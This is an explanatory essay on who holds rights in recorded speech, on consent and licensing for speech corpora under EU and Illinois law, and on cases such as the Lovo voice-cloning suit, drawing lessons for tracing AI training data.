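# Consent, licensing and withdrawal in speech datasets, and what they teach about tracing AI training data

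## Who holds rights in a recorded voice

A speech corpus is a collection of recorded speech, usually with transcripts and speaker labels, prepared for research or training software. The speaker is the person on a recording, and the custodian is the body, often a university or a company, that holds the corpus and decides who may have it. Custodians have had to work out who agreed to a recording, what the agreement covers and what to do when a speaker wants to withdraw. Companies that train large AI models now face the same problems with text, images and video.

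Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited 95 public speech datasets from 1990 to 2024, totalling about 775,000 hours in 260 languages. A typical entry in a speech dataset is a short audio clip with its transcript, a code number for the speaker and perhaps the speaker's age, sex and region. Speech recognition software learns to turn audio into text from pairs of clips and transcripts. Speech synthesis software learns to produce a voice from text. Some newer models take in and produce audio with no transcript in between, so they can pick up tone and hesitation as well as words.

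The same recordings can often serve all of these. Longpre and colleagues concentrated on recognition datasets partly because developers can reuse them for synthesis. Someone who read sentences aloud to improve dictation software may therefore end up helping to build a voice generator. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019), which sets out the views of lawyers and speech engineers, counts both recording people without their consent and this kind of use beyond the original permission as intrusions on privacy.

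### The permissions on one clip

A 30-second podcast clip might contain a recording of an actor in a café reading a passage from a 2015 novel while a waiter behind the actor repeats an order.

The actor has a privacy interest in the clip because people can recognise the voice. That interest grows if someone uses the clip to compute a voiceprint, a numerical description of the voice that can identify the speaker in other recordings.

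The actor probably has performer's rights too. The 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty gives rights over recordings to people who act, sing, deliver or declaim literary or artistic works. Actors often sign these rights over to a producer. A person chatting on the phone about the weather usually has no such rights, because they aren't performing a work.

The podcast company that made a recording usually holds the rights in the recording itself. The United States treats a sound recording as a copyright work, while EU law gives its producer a related right, but in both places anyone who wants to copy the file needs permission or a legal exception.

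The novelist or the publisher holds copyright in the words, so one of them must give permission. The actor would not need this permission to read *Pride and Prejudice*, which is out of copyright. This helps to explain why LibriSpeech, a widely used English corpus, consists of volunteers' readings of public-domain books.

The waiter may not know that anyone was recording. Voice assistants often record people in the same position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addresses this in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines distinguish between a device's registered owner, guests who use it knowingly and people who set it off by accident, and they warn that microphones also pick up third parties in the background.

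So four parties have a say over half a minute of sound, the actor on two separate grounds. Processing the clip changes who has a say. A transcript contains nobody's voice but still reproduces the novel. A synthetic copy of the actor's voice reading a weather report contains neither the novel nor the original recording, but people who know the actor would still recognise the voice.

### Consent and licence

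Consent here means a speaker's agreement to stated uses of a recording. A licence is permission from a rights holder to copy and use a dataset. Different people give them, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose the podcast company licenses its whole archive to an AI developer in a signed contract at a fair price. The licence is valid, but the waiter still hasn't agreed to anything, and the actor may have agreed to a podcast but not to a voice model. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, the standard forms that many dataset builders use, makes this limit explicit by excluding privacy and publicity rights from what is licensed.

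It is just as easy to get the speakers' consent but overlook the rights in the text they read. A university might recruit 200 students, explain the project properly, get their signed consent and have them read newspaper articles aloud. If nobody asked the newspaper for permission, the university may have no right to distribute the recordings.

Speech dataset licences often omit restrictions that apply to the source material. Longpre and colleagues found that 26% of the speech hours in their audit came under a licence with non-commercial restrictions, while 78% traced back to at least one source with such restrictions. Much of the gap arises because people build datasets from websites and social media, then attach a more generous licence than the source allows. These figures cover only licences and website terms, so a corpus could match its sources on both and still contain thousands of speakers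 who have never heard of it.

*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), a set of questions for people who document speech datasets, asks about the speakers separately. The questions cover whether speakers knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they had a way to revoke consent later or for certain uses. Showing that speakers knew about the collection doesn't show that they consented or could revoke consent.

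Collecting speech without consent can be lawful if the custodian has another legal ground. *Lahjoita puhetta* ("donate speech", 2022) describes a Finnish campaign that invited the public to contribute recordings. The speakers volunteered, which most people would call consenting, but the organisers chose "legitimate interest" as their legal basis. They also wrote a data protection policy and weighed their purpose against the risks to donors.

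That choice affects what a custodian can honestly tell speakers. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), which examines consent for voice assistants, one participant objected that talk of consent is misleading when the legal basis is legitimate interest. The UK regulator similarly advises organisations not to ask for consent if they would process the data anyway. There is a good case for still asking people, as a matter of decency, but the form should then make clear what happens to the data of anyone who refuses.

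### Four ways of obtaining speech

Nearly all speech in training data has come by one of four routes, and each has a counterpart in the training of large models.

| Source of the speech | Corpus or product | Counterpart for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited speakers | Switchboard, telephone conversations between recruited callers in the United States | Contractors who write and rate model answers for pay |
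| Volunteers | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated recordings | OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote to train chat assistants |
| Published recordings | The web audio behind Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model | Web crawls such as Common Crawl |
| Users of a product | Amazon's Alexa voice assistant | Users' conversations with chatbots |

A custodian who recruits speakers can collect a signature from each of them. Volunteers usually agree through a web page, which can work at scale. *Beyond Extraction*, an Open Source Initiative talk on the work of the Mozilla Data Collective, reports that more than a million people have contributed 36,000 hours to Common Voice under terms that waive copyright.

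A developer who uses published recordings has no contact with the speakers. The same talk describes Whisper's training speech as "likely gathered without the consent of the speakers". Outsiders cannot confirm this because OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings.

Users of a product have a relationship with the company, but they use the product to play music or set a timer. Disputes start when the company uses the audio for something else. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, a page on a class-action tracking site, reports that a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created voiceprints.

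In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, telephone platforms, recruited participants and audiobooks were the main sources of speech data until about 2017. Internet video overtook them from 2018, with YouTube by far the largest source. Dataset builders now rely more on recordings they collect without contacting the speaker.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to a person who is directly or indirectly identifiable, so a recognisable voice qualifies even without a name attached.

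Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and the controller needs one of six legal grounds. Three matter most for speech:

- the speaker has consented to one or more specific purposes;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the speaker;
- the controller or someone else has a legitimate interest, and the speaker's own interests and rights do not override it.

A contract with the user is a legal ground for the processing a voice assistant needs to answer a request. But the EDPB considers training on the same recording a separate purpose that needs its own legal ground, because the assistant already works without that training.

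The legal basis for processing a recording also determines how a speaker can leave a dataset. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove it and make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Where the controller relies on legitimate interest, the speaker has no consent to withdraw but can object, and the controller may continue processing if it has overriding grounds. Research projects may also refuse erasure where it would make their work impossible or seriously impair it.

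Two more duties bear directly on tracing data. A controller that got a recording from somewhere other than the speaker must tell the speaker the source within a month. It is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect speakers in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Unless it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, a controller that erases a recording must also inform every recipient, so it needs a list of them.

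The regulation bans processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which might fit a podcast host but fits the waiter badly. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the ban covers voice recordings, like photographs, only when someone uses technical means to identify the person, even though the guidelines call voice data "inherently biometric". Training a recogniser on a clip therefore needs an ordinary legal ground, while matching the clip against stored voiceprints also needs an exception. Corpus builders also use voiceprints to group unnamed voices, so that each speaker gets a single code. The guidelines, which were written for smart speakers, do not settle whether this counts as identification.

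Developers may soon find it easier to establish the ordinary legal ground. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state expressly that developers may process personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that ground, but its use for training has been legally contested. The GDPR would still cover recognisable voices, because the member states would keep its present definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes are not yet in force, and negotiations will start only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

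### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and iris scans. Before a private entity collects, buys or otherwise obtains a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The entity must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the voiceprint when the purpose is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the entity, whichever comes first.

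The act has no counterpart to legitimate interest. It forbids selling or otherwise profiting from voiceprints, even with the person's consent. Sharing a voiceprint generally requires consent, with exceptions such as court orders and financial transactions the person requested.

Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. An amendment of August 2024 limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, but a company that unlawfully collects data from 10,000 people could still owe $10 million at the lower rate. The limit for disclosure applies per recipient. On that wording, a custodian that sent the same voiceprints to five laboratories could owe each speaker damages five times.

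The reach of the Illinois act depends on what counts as a voiceprint, a word the act leaves undefined. EU law covers the recording, whereas the Illinois act covers a measurement taken from it. A company that stores a million hours of speech and never measures a voice therefore has heavy duties under EU law and arguably none under the Illinois act. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case about Messenger users' voices. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the parties still dispute whether Meta obtained the recordings in a way capable of identifying the speaker. The same issue arises in the nine suits that Illinois voice professionals filed in May 2026 over public recordings. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, describes those suits as unproven.

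Permission can decide a case before the court reaches other questions. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a separate claim under California law failed because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data.

### Voice and text as training data

Text and speech reach developers by the same four routes. Both can be personal data and can include someone else's copyrighted work, and both are copied so many times that their origin becomes unclear.

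Text and voice recordings differ in how easily they identify someone once the name is removed. Writing style can identify an author, but a transcript of 30 seconds of talk has about 75 words, which is very little to go on. A recording of the same words is enough for a friend to recognise the speaker, and often enough for software. The EDPB considers voice recordings especially hard to anonymise, since both the message and the sound of the voice can identify someone. A leak is also permanent. The Illinois General Assembly noted in its act that people can change a social security number but not their biology.

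A speech clip usually has one or two speakers, while a forum thread or an encyclopedia article may have hundreds of authors, many of them using pseudonyms. Asking every speaker for permission is therefore at least imaginable for a speech corpus. A custodian can also attach a speaker code to each clip and later use it to find and delete that person's recordings, but web text rarely comes with anything similar.

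If a corpus has no speaker labels, a person who wants to withdraw could send in a new voice sample, and the custodian could search for matching recordings. Under EU law, a controller that cannot tell whose data it holds need not act on an erasure request unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible, which could include a voice sample. But the search would require computing voiceprints for all the other speakers too. The EDPB objects to the same problem in voice assistants, where recognising one user subjects everyone else in the room to biometric processing. A custodian can avoid this search by assigning speaker codes at the time of recording.

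## Asking speakers before recording them

A custodian that recruits its speakers can show each one a form, or at least play a notice, before recording. Many of the best-known corpora were collected this way long before software could copy a voice from a short clip, so their speakers had no reason to ask about cloning.

### Telephone calls and meetings

Texas Instruments collected Switchboard, a set of about 2,400 phone conversations, in 1990 and 1991 for research on recognising speech and identifying speakers. It recruited 543 people across the United States. An automated operator connected two strangers, gave them a topic and recorded each side of the call separately. They could chat first, and the recording began when one of them pressed a key.

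The Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data at the University of Pennsylvania, used a similar method on a larger scale for the Fisher corpus in 2003. It paid people to talk for up to ten minutes on an assigned topic and asked each person to take part in only a few calls. The corpus has nearly 11,700 conversations.

These callers knew that a machine was recording them and that researchers wanted the speech. But pressing a key to start a recording shows only that a caller knew about it, not that the caller agreed to commercial use or to a synthetic copy of their voice.

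Another weakness of agreeing in advance is that people don't yet know what they will say. This matters most in real meetings, where someone may criticise an absent colleague or mention a friend's illness. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley recorded about 72 hours of its own research meetings for the ICSI Meeting Corpus. Before releasing the recordings, it let participants review the transcripts and ask for passages to be removed. It then covered those passages in the audio with a tone.

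A European research consortium recorded about 100 hours of meetings for the AMI Meeting Corpus, and participants could also have passages removed before release. Most AMI meetings carried less risk because the participants were playing members of a team designing a remote control.

Speakers can review their transcripts fairly quickly. Someone who made three ten-minute calls for Fisher would have about 4,500 words to read, assuming 150 words were spoken a minute. The custodian has the harder job, because it must contact thousands of people and decide what to do about those who never reply. Speakers can also use a transcript to spot a remark they regret, but not to learn how someone will use their voice ten years later.

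### Open donation and controlled access

Mozilla's Common Voice mostly avoids recording unguarded remarks by giving volunteers sentences to read, and volunteers can listen to a clip before submitting it. Mozilla requires them to release their contributions under CC0, a Creative Commons document that waives a contributor's rights instead of licensing them.

CC0 goes further than the Creative Commons 4.0 licences, which waive contributors' own privacy and publicity rights only as far as the licensed uses require. CC0 waives a contributor's publicity and privacy rights in an "image or likeness" as far as the law allows. It doesn't mention voices, so lawyers could disagree about whether contributors also give up control over clones of their voices. Volunteers can't use CC0 to sign away their rights under the GDPR.

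A volunteer who reads these terms learns that almost anyone may use the clip for almost anything, including selling it or training a voice generator. That is at least candid, and it avoids making a narrower promise that a later user could break. But someone who wants only to improve Welsh dictation can't limit the clip to that use. Mozilla can delete a clip from later releases, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

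The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois instead controls access to its recordings by requiring organisations to sign an agreement. It pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy to record speech for training software to recognise what they say. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) combined 61 corpora for research on dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by nerve damage or disease. More than half of its dysarthric speakers (1,236 of 2,057) came from the Speech Accessibility Project.

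The recipients' agreement allows commercial use of trained models, but the speakers are not parties to it. They need to learn of that permission from their own consent form, since some would happily contribute to a university's work but not to a company's product.

### When a stated purpose is too narrow

The consent form for the University of Ghana's UGAkan corpus is narrower than the corpus's licence. *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 hours of speech in Akan, a major Ghanaian language, from people with a stammer, cerebral palsy, a cleft palate or a speech disorder after a stroke. The speakers described pictures in their own words, and could play back each recording and delete it before it went any further.

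Participants read and accepted the consent form in a phone app. The form explained the project's purpose, the intended use of the data, the payment and their right to withdraw at any time. According to Muller and colleagues, it limits use of the recordings to training a speech recognition model.

The university released the corpus under a Creative Commons attribution licence, which permits many other uses, including commercial ones. Wiafe and colleagues also recommend the data for speech synthesis, and the download page lists "Text-to-Speech" among its categories (Abdulai, Salihs and colleagues, 2025, *UGAkan-ImpairedSpeechData*).

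Someone who finds the corpus online therefore sees a broad licence and a suggestion to build synthetic voices, but not the limit in the form. A participant would reasonably take a stated purpose as a limit, even if whoever wrote the form meant only to describe the project in simple words.

The right to withdraw also conflicts with the licence, because a custodian cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence from people who already have a copy. A person's recordings may be hard to find, too. In UGAkan, for example, Muller and colleagues discovered 339 recordings shared across nine speaker codes.

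They hold individual consent records for only a few of their 61 corpora. The others could have similar mismatches that nobody relying on the licences would notice.

A form can also permit one modern use and rule out another. In *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech models can detect pronunciation errors. They recorded 199 bilingual children aged three to seven and kept 334 recordings on which two trained listeners agreed exactly. The consent form expressly allowed them to test other companies' commercial speech recognition models on this speech.

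That permission matters because testing a commercial model usually means sending the audio to the company that runs it. The researchers also used CMU Kids, a children's corpus from the 1990s. Its licence forbids passing the data to third parties, so they left commercial models out of that test.

The PEDBench form did not allow public release of the children's speech. The researchers plan to release recordings by adult actors and synthetic speech, and keep the children's recordings as a private test set. This protects the children, but the public recordings are a poor substitute. The researchers trained versions of one model that scored 90 out of 100 on acted speech but only 63 on the children's. A developer with access only to the acted speech could easily think a product was ready for classrooms.

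Asking parents a separate question about publication might have allowed the researchers to release only the recordings of children whose parents agreed. The researchers would still have needed to explain that publication is hard to reverse and that a child of four may object at fourteen.

### What voice actors sign

Professional voice actors usually work under contracts, but many of those contracts protect them poorly. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 actors with four to 20 years' experience.

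One actor had recorded the original male voice for a large technology company's voice assistant. The contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". The actor, who regretted not having a lawyer read it, later learned from family and a friend that other companies were renting the voice. It had been used in commercials and a video game without further payment to the actor.

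In other cases, the person who needed to see a clause never saw it. An audiobook publisher signed a contract attachment that allowed voice replication, but the narrator never saw the attachment. Another actor had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the game's developers didn't see it and synthesised the actor's voice.

Auditions are risky because actors send recordings before they have a contract. Five interviewees had heard their audition recordings in released work. Clients often make actors sign confidentiality agreements at this stage but make no similar promise about the recordings.

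Some actors can negotiate. One actor's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI, and they turned down the job when the client refused. Others attach a standard AI clause from the National Association of Voice Actors. Newcomers without an agent often accept unclear terms.

These are the actors' own accounts, and 20 interviews can't establish how common each problem is. But they show that restrictions in a contract are of little use if the recording is shared without them.

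### The Lovo case

In New York, two voice actors sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, over what its staff had told them. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, US District Judge Oetken (2025) ruled in July on which claims could proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what happened.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold their recordings through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman's buyer was an anonymous user whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as a Lovo employee. The buyer wrote in 2020 that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and, when Lehrman asked for a guarantee, promised not to use the scripts for anything else. Lehrman received $1,200.

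Sage's buyer, allegedly a Lovo co-founder using a screen name, described the 2019 job as test scripts for radio advertisements. The buyer said the recordings would "only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". Sage was to receive $400. Like Lehrman, she delivered the recordings only after getting these assurances.

The actors allege that they discovered the clones when they heard a podcast narrator who sounded like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It acknowledged making both voices from the Fiverr recordings but said it had full permission.

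Oetken let the contract claims proceed because the Fiverr messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use. That was enough for a written agreement, even though Lovo's staff had used screen names. He also allowed claims under New York's Civil Rights Law, which restricts using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. He let some consumer protection claims proceed too, because Lovo had promised its customers commercial rights it may not have had.

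Copyright law helped the actors much less. Sage could pursue Lovo for playing the original recording in promotional material. But the legal commentary *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) explains that copyright in a recording covers copies of those exact sounds, not a new recording in the same voice. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the complaint didn't explain what training involved or which right it infringed, though the actors could try again.

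Fiverr's standard terms also favoured the actors. Buyers on Fiverr generally own the freelance work they commission, because the terms treat it as made for hire, but buyers of voice recordings get only "basic rights" and must pay extra to use a recording in advertising. Speakers who don't think to ask for a guarantee need default terms like these.

The case has not produced a final decision. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused it in May 2026, after Lovo filed to liquidate and before a June hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000, so the actors may recover little even if they prove that Lovo broke its promises.

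### Saying yes to a clone

Some voice cloning services make speakers record a consent statement. For Microsoft's personal voice service, speakers must give their full name and state that they are aware that a named company will use their recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice".

The customer types in the speaker's and company's names, which must match those in the recorded statement. Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the same person speaks in the recordings used to clone the voice. Systems that do this normally compute a voiceprint from each recording and check that the two are similar enough. The check is therefore itself biometric, and in Illinois a company may need a written release before running it.

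A statement like this would have made the deception alleged in the Lovo case much harder. Lehrman would have had to say aloud that a company was going to copy his voice, which is difficult to pass off as academic research.

But someone who already has recordings of the victim can fake the statement. Microsoft publishes the wording and accepts a prerecorded file, so an attacker could generate the statement with a different cloning tool. A voiceprint comparison may not catch this, because the fake statement imitates the voice in those recordings.

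Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that makes it harder to reuse old audio:

1. A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker consents to the use of a named cloning model, plus another sentence with a good variety of sounds.
2. The speaker reads both aloud, preferably into a live microphone with no option to upload a file.
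3. Speech recognition software checks the words against the text.
4. If they match, the cloning model starts and uses that same recording as its sample of the voice.

The consent recording is also the voice sample, so there is no second recording to compare it with. If somebody else reads the sentence, the system clones that person's voice. A developer who adapts the code to clone a voice from other files, an option Hugging Face suggests, would need to compare those files with the consent recording.

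Hugging Face admits that the method is not foolproof, because another speech generator could produce the new sentence. An attacker could then play that audio into the microphone. Hugging Face suggests adding voiceprint comparison, checks on the audio's origin, or data from the recording device. The last two look more promising, because comparing voiceprints would catch a different person reading the sentence but probably not a good clone. None of these measures stops someone from using cloning software that has no consent check.

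### Five uses under three forms

The table shows what a custodian may do with recordings made under three of these agreements. "No" means the use is forbidden or falls outside the stated purpose. "Not stated" means the published account of the form doesn't mention the use, and a careful custodian should treat that as a no until it has read the form.

| Use | UGAkan form | PEDBench form for children's speech | Microsoft's spoken statement |
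|---|---|---|---|
| Training speech recognition | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Publishing the audio | Doubtful | No | No |
| Cloning the voice | No | Not stated | Yes, by the named company |
| Reselling the recordings | Doubtful | Not stated | No |
| Testing outside models | Doubtful | Yes, for commercial speech recognition | No |

It is doubtful whether the consent form covers publishing UGAkan. Publication helps other people train speech recognition, which the form allows, but also lets them use the recordings in ways the form doesn't allow. Resale raises the same problem, although a contract could limit the buyer to speech recognition. A literal reading of the form would also exclude testing a recogniser, because testing isn't training. Most participants probably wouldn't mind, but the custodian would be guessing.

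The PEDBench permission also needs interpretation, because it covers commercial speech recognition models, and two of the systems tested, GPT-Audio-1.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, are general models that can do much more than transcribe. The researchers used them only to write down the sounds in the recordings, which fits the permission well. Forms will stay useful longer if they name the task, because the kinds of model that perform it keep changing.

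No use has a clear yes in more than one column. If the custodian merged the three sets of recordings and lost track of which form applied to each set, no use would remain that all the speakers had clearly agreed to.

### What a form needs now

The failures above suggest that a consent form for speech should include:

- a separate yes or no for training recognition, training speech synthesis, cloning the speaker's own voice, testing other companies' models and publishing the audio;
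- the real name of the organisation, who else may receive the recordings, and whether it may sell them, including after a takeover or bankruptcy;
- the personal details that will accompany the audio, such as age or a medical condition;
- the rules for derived data, meaning transcripts, voiceprints and synthetic speech made from the recordings;
- how to review a recording and withdraw it, with a speaker code to quote, and what the custodian cannot undo after publication or training;
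- a date on which permission ends or the custodian asks again, and any payment for new uses;
- a duty to pass these limits on to everyone who receives the recordings.

The main argument against separate choices is that they complicate the form and the corpus. A custodian has to store each answer with the speaker code and filter the recordings before every new use. Researchers also can't foresee every useful experiment, which is why the GDPR's introductory text allows consent to broad areas of scientific research. A custodian could reasonably ask for broad permission to do recognition research, but should ask separately about cloning and publication, since they expose the speaker to much more harm.

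People who write or rate training data for AI models typically assign all rights in their work to the company that hires them, which can then reuse or sell it as it likes. These terms are easier to defend for text than for speech, because a worked answer about tax law doesn't let the buyer impersonate its author. They are harder to defend when contractors write about their own lives or record themselves talking.

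Some terms for voices and faces are just as broad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had asked staff to sign a release covering both. The release gave the company a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence that it could pass on to others. Such a release would probably cover all five uses in the table.

Staff may also find it hard to refuse an employer, as may patients whose therapist helps with recruitment. Therapists did this for UGAkan. A form in either setting should state that refusing carries no penalty, and someone other than the manager or therapist should collect the answers.

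Outsiders can rarely compare these terms because labs seldom publish their contracts with data workers. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, OpenAI explained how it chose its contractors and reproduced their instructions, but did not include the terms on reuse. A lab could publish its blank forms, with the number of people who signed each version, without naming any contributor.

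## Using recordings that are already public

Corpus builders took speech from broadcasts before they could take it from the web. In the late 1990s the Linguistic Data Consortium distributed about 100 hours of American radio and television news under agreements with the broadcasters. The people interviewed in the broadcasts had no part in those agreements.

Two technical advances then made published recordings far more useful. First, when a recording's text already exists, as with an audiobook, software can make a rough transcript, line it up with the text, cut the audio into short clips and discard those that don't match. This spares dataset builders most of the work of transcribing by hand, which takes several times as long as the recording lasts. Second, from about 2020, methods such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0 let models learn a great deal from audio with no transcript, so almost any recording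 became worth collecting.

The table lists seven collections of published speech. It gives practical steps under "What a speaker can do", but none of them affects copies that other people have already downloaded.

| Collection | Size | Source | Permission relied on | What a speaker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (2015) | About 1,000 hours | LibriVox audiobooks | Readers put their recordings in the public domain | Ask the host to remove the clips |
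| VoxPopuli (2021) | 400,000 hours, 1,800 of them transcribed | European Parliament | The Parliament's terms for reuse | Object under EU data protection law |
| People's Speech (2021) | 30,000 hours | Mainly the Internet Archive | Licence tags chosen by uploaders | Ask the uploader, the archive or the corpus builder to delete the file |
| Unsupervised People's Speech (2025) | More than 1 million hours | Internet Archive | Licence tags chosen by uploaders | The same |
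| VoxCeleb (2017 and 2018) | More than 2,000 hours | YouTube interviews | None from speakers; offered for research | Ask Oxford University to remove the clips |
| GigaSpeech (2021) | 40,000 hours, 10,000 of them with checked transcripts | Audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube | None from speakers; non-commercial use only | Ask the builders to remove the clips |
| Whisper's training data (2022) | 680,000 hours | The web | None stated | Write to OpenAI without knowing whether it used the recording |

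### Volunteer readers and politicians

LibriVox volunteers have recorded out-of-copyright books since 2005. LibriVox tells them that anyone may use the recordings for any purpose, including selling them. LibriSpeech was built from these recordings, so both its text and its audio were free to use. It includes a file that lists all 2,484 readers by their LibriVox names, so readers can find their own clips in minutes.

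LibriSpeech has the clearest permission of the seven, but someone who read a novel aloud in 2008 was probably thinking only of listeners. In 2019 Google researchers released LibriTTS, a dataset of the same kind of audiobook recordings, prepared for speech synthesis. The volunteers' terms allow companies to train voice generators on these recordings, and NVIDIA lists LibriTTS among the training data for one of its generators, according to Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), the opening document in a lawsuit over voice data.

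Meta's researchers built VoxPopuli from speeches at European Parliament events between 2009 and 2020. The Parliament generally allows reuse if the user acknowledges the source. Elected politicians speaking in a public chamber have perhaps the weakest claim to be left out of a speech corpus.

But the main speakers are probably interpreters, not politicians. The Parliament interprets its debates into more than 20 languages, and VoxPopuli includes those interpretations, so one politician's speech in Danish can add the voices of 20 interpreters to the corpus. Interpreters speak in public because their job requires it, usually without being named. A custodian who justifies the corpus by politicians' public role still needs a separate justification for using the interpreters' voices.

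### Licence tags set by uploaders

MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks and datasets, built People's Speech by searching for recordings with Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use. Most came from the Internet Archive, a digital library to which anyone can upload. MLCommons then collected over a million hours for an unsupervised successor, which didn't need transcripts. Checking it all would take one person more than 500 years at 2,000 hours of listening a year, so MLCommons had to rely on the licence tags.

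The licence tag on a public recording can be wrong. Suppose a fan records a radio series and uploads it under a Creative Commons licence. The fan doesn't own the recording and cannot license it, so a corpus builder who copies the file in good faith still has no permission from the station.

A licence tag can also be correct about copyright even if people in the recording never agreed to its reuse. For example, a local historian might interview a neighbour about a factory closure and publish the recording under a Creative Commons licence. The historian can license the recording because they made it. The neighbour agreed to talk about the factory, but the historian's licence can't provide the neighbour's consent to anything else.

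YouTube has the same weakness, because uploaders can choose a Creative Commons licence there too. Researchers used that tag to assemble YODAS, a corpus of more than 500,000 hours in over 100 languages. In August 2025 NVIDIA built Granary, a corpus of about a million hours, from YODAS, YouTube-Commons (another collection of Creative Commons videos), VoxPopuli and a large set of LibriVox audiobooks. Loevy & Loevy report that NVIDIA used Granary to train two speech models that anyone can download. One uploader's mistake can therefore pass through two corpora and into a model without anyone looking at the original video again.

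Builders can catch some of these errors with little effort. Audio fingerprinting, which music recognition apps use, would find the same recording under two accounts with different licences. Builders could also prefer accounts that belong to the broadcaster or the speaker. But they can only learn what the neighbour agreed to by asking.

### Online video and podcasts without a licence

Researchers at Oxford University built VoxCeleb to train and test software that recognises people by voice. They started with a list of celebrities and searched YouTube for interviews with each one. Software then tracked the faces in each video, checked which face was moving in time with the speech and compared it with photographs of the celebrity. If the face matched, the researchers labelled the clip with that person's name. The collection eventually covered more than 7,000 people.

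The celebrities did not have to agree to the use of their recordings. The researchers licensed their own work under Creative Commons and stated that copyright in the videos stayed with the owners. Celebrities expect strangers to recognise their voices, so the direct harm to them may be small. But the clips help developers build systems that can recognise anyone's voice, including those of people who have never appeared in public.

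GigaSpeech also says that its builders don't own the copyright in the audio. They ask anyone who wants it to fill in a form and agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. The builders therefore have a list of recipients, which most open corpora lack, but the podcasters didn't set these conditions.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper describes the model's training data only as audio paired with transcripts on the internet. It does not name the websites or say that speakers gave permission, but it does explain how OpenAI removed transcripts generated by other speech recognition systems so that Whisper wouldn't learn their mistakes. OpenAI trained a later version on a million hours of web audio plus four million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed. OpenAI has published the model's parameters, so it couldn't recall the model even if it agreed to remove someone's recording.

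### A datasheet that admits a gap

Builders can at least be open about what they don't know. *The VVAD-LRS3 Dataset for Visual Voice Activity Detection* (Lubitz, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) describes 44,489 short, silent clips of people's faces for training robots to detect by sight whether someone is talking. Lubitz and colleagues made the clips from LRS3, a lip-reading corpus that other researchers had cut from 5,594 TED and TEDx talks on YouTube.

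Their paper ends with a datasheet, a standard list of questions and answers about a dataset. They answer yes to the question of whether the speakers knew about the collection, because TED speakers sign a release that lets TED record a talk and publish it online. They also answer yes to whether the speakers consented to the collection and use of their data. When asked how speakers could revoke that consent, they reply that they know of no mechanism and that "this would depend on mechanisms at TED".

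The answer about revocation is useful because the next custodian can learn from it not to promise withdrawal. The answer about consent overstates what speakers agreed to. As Lubitz and colleagues describe it, the release covers recording and publishing a talk, and a speaker could sign it without imagining a dataset for robots. TED couldn't fix the problem alone, because the dataset contains its own copies of the images and the clips would stay online even if TED deleted the talk from YouTube.

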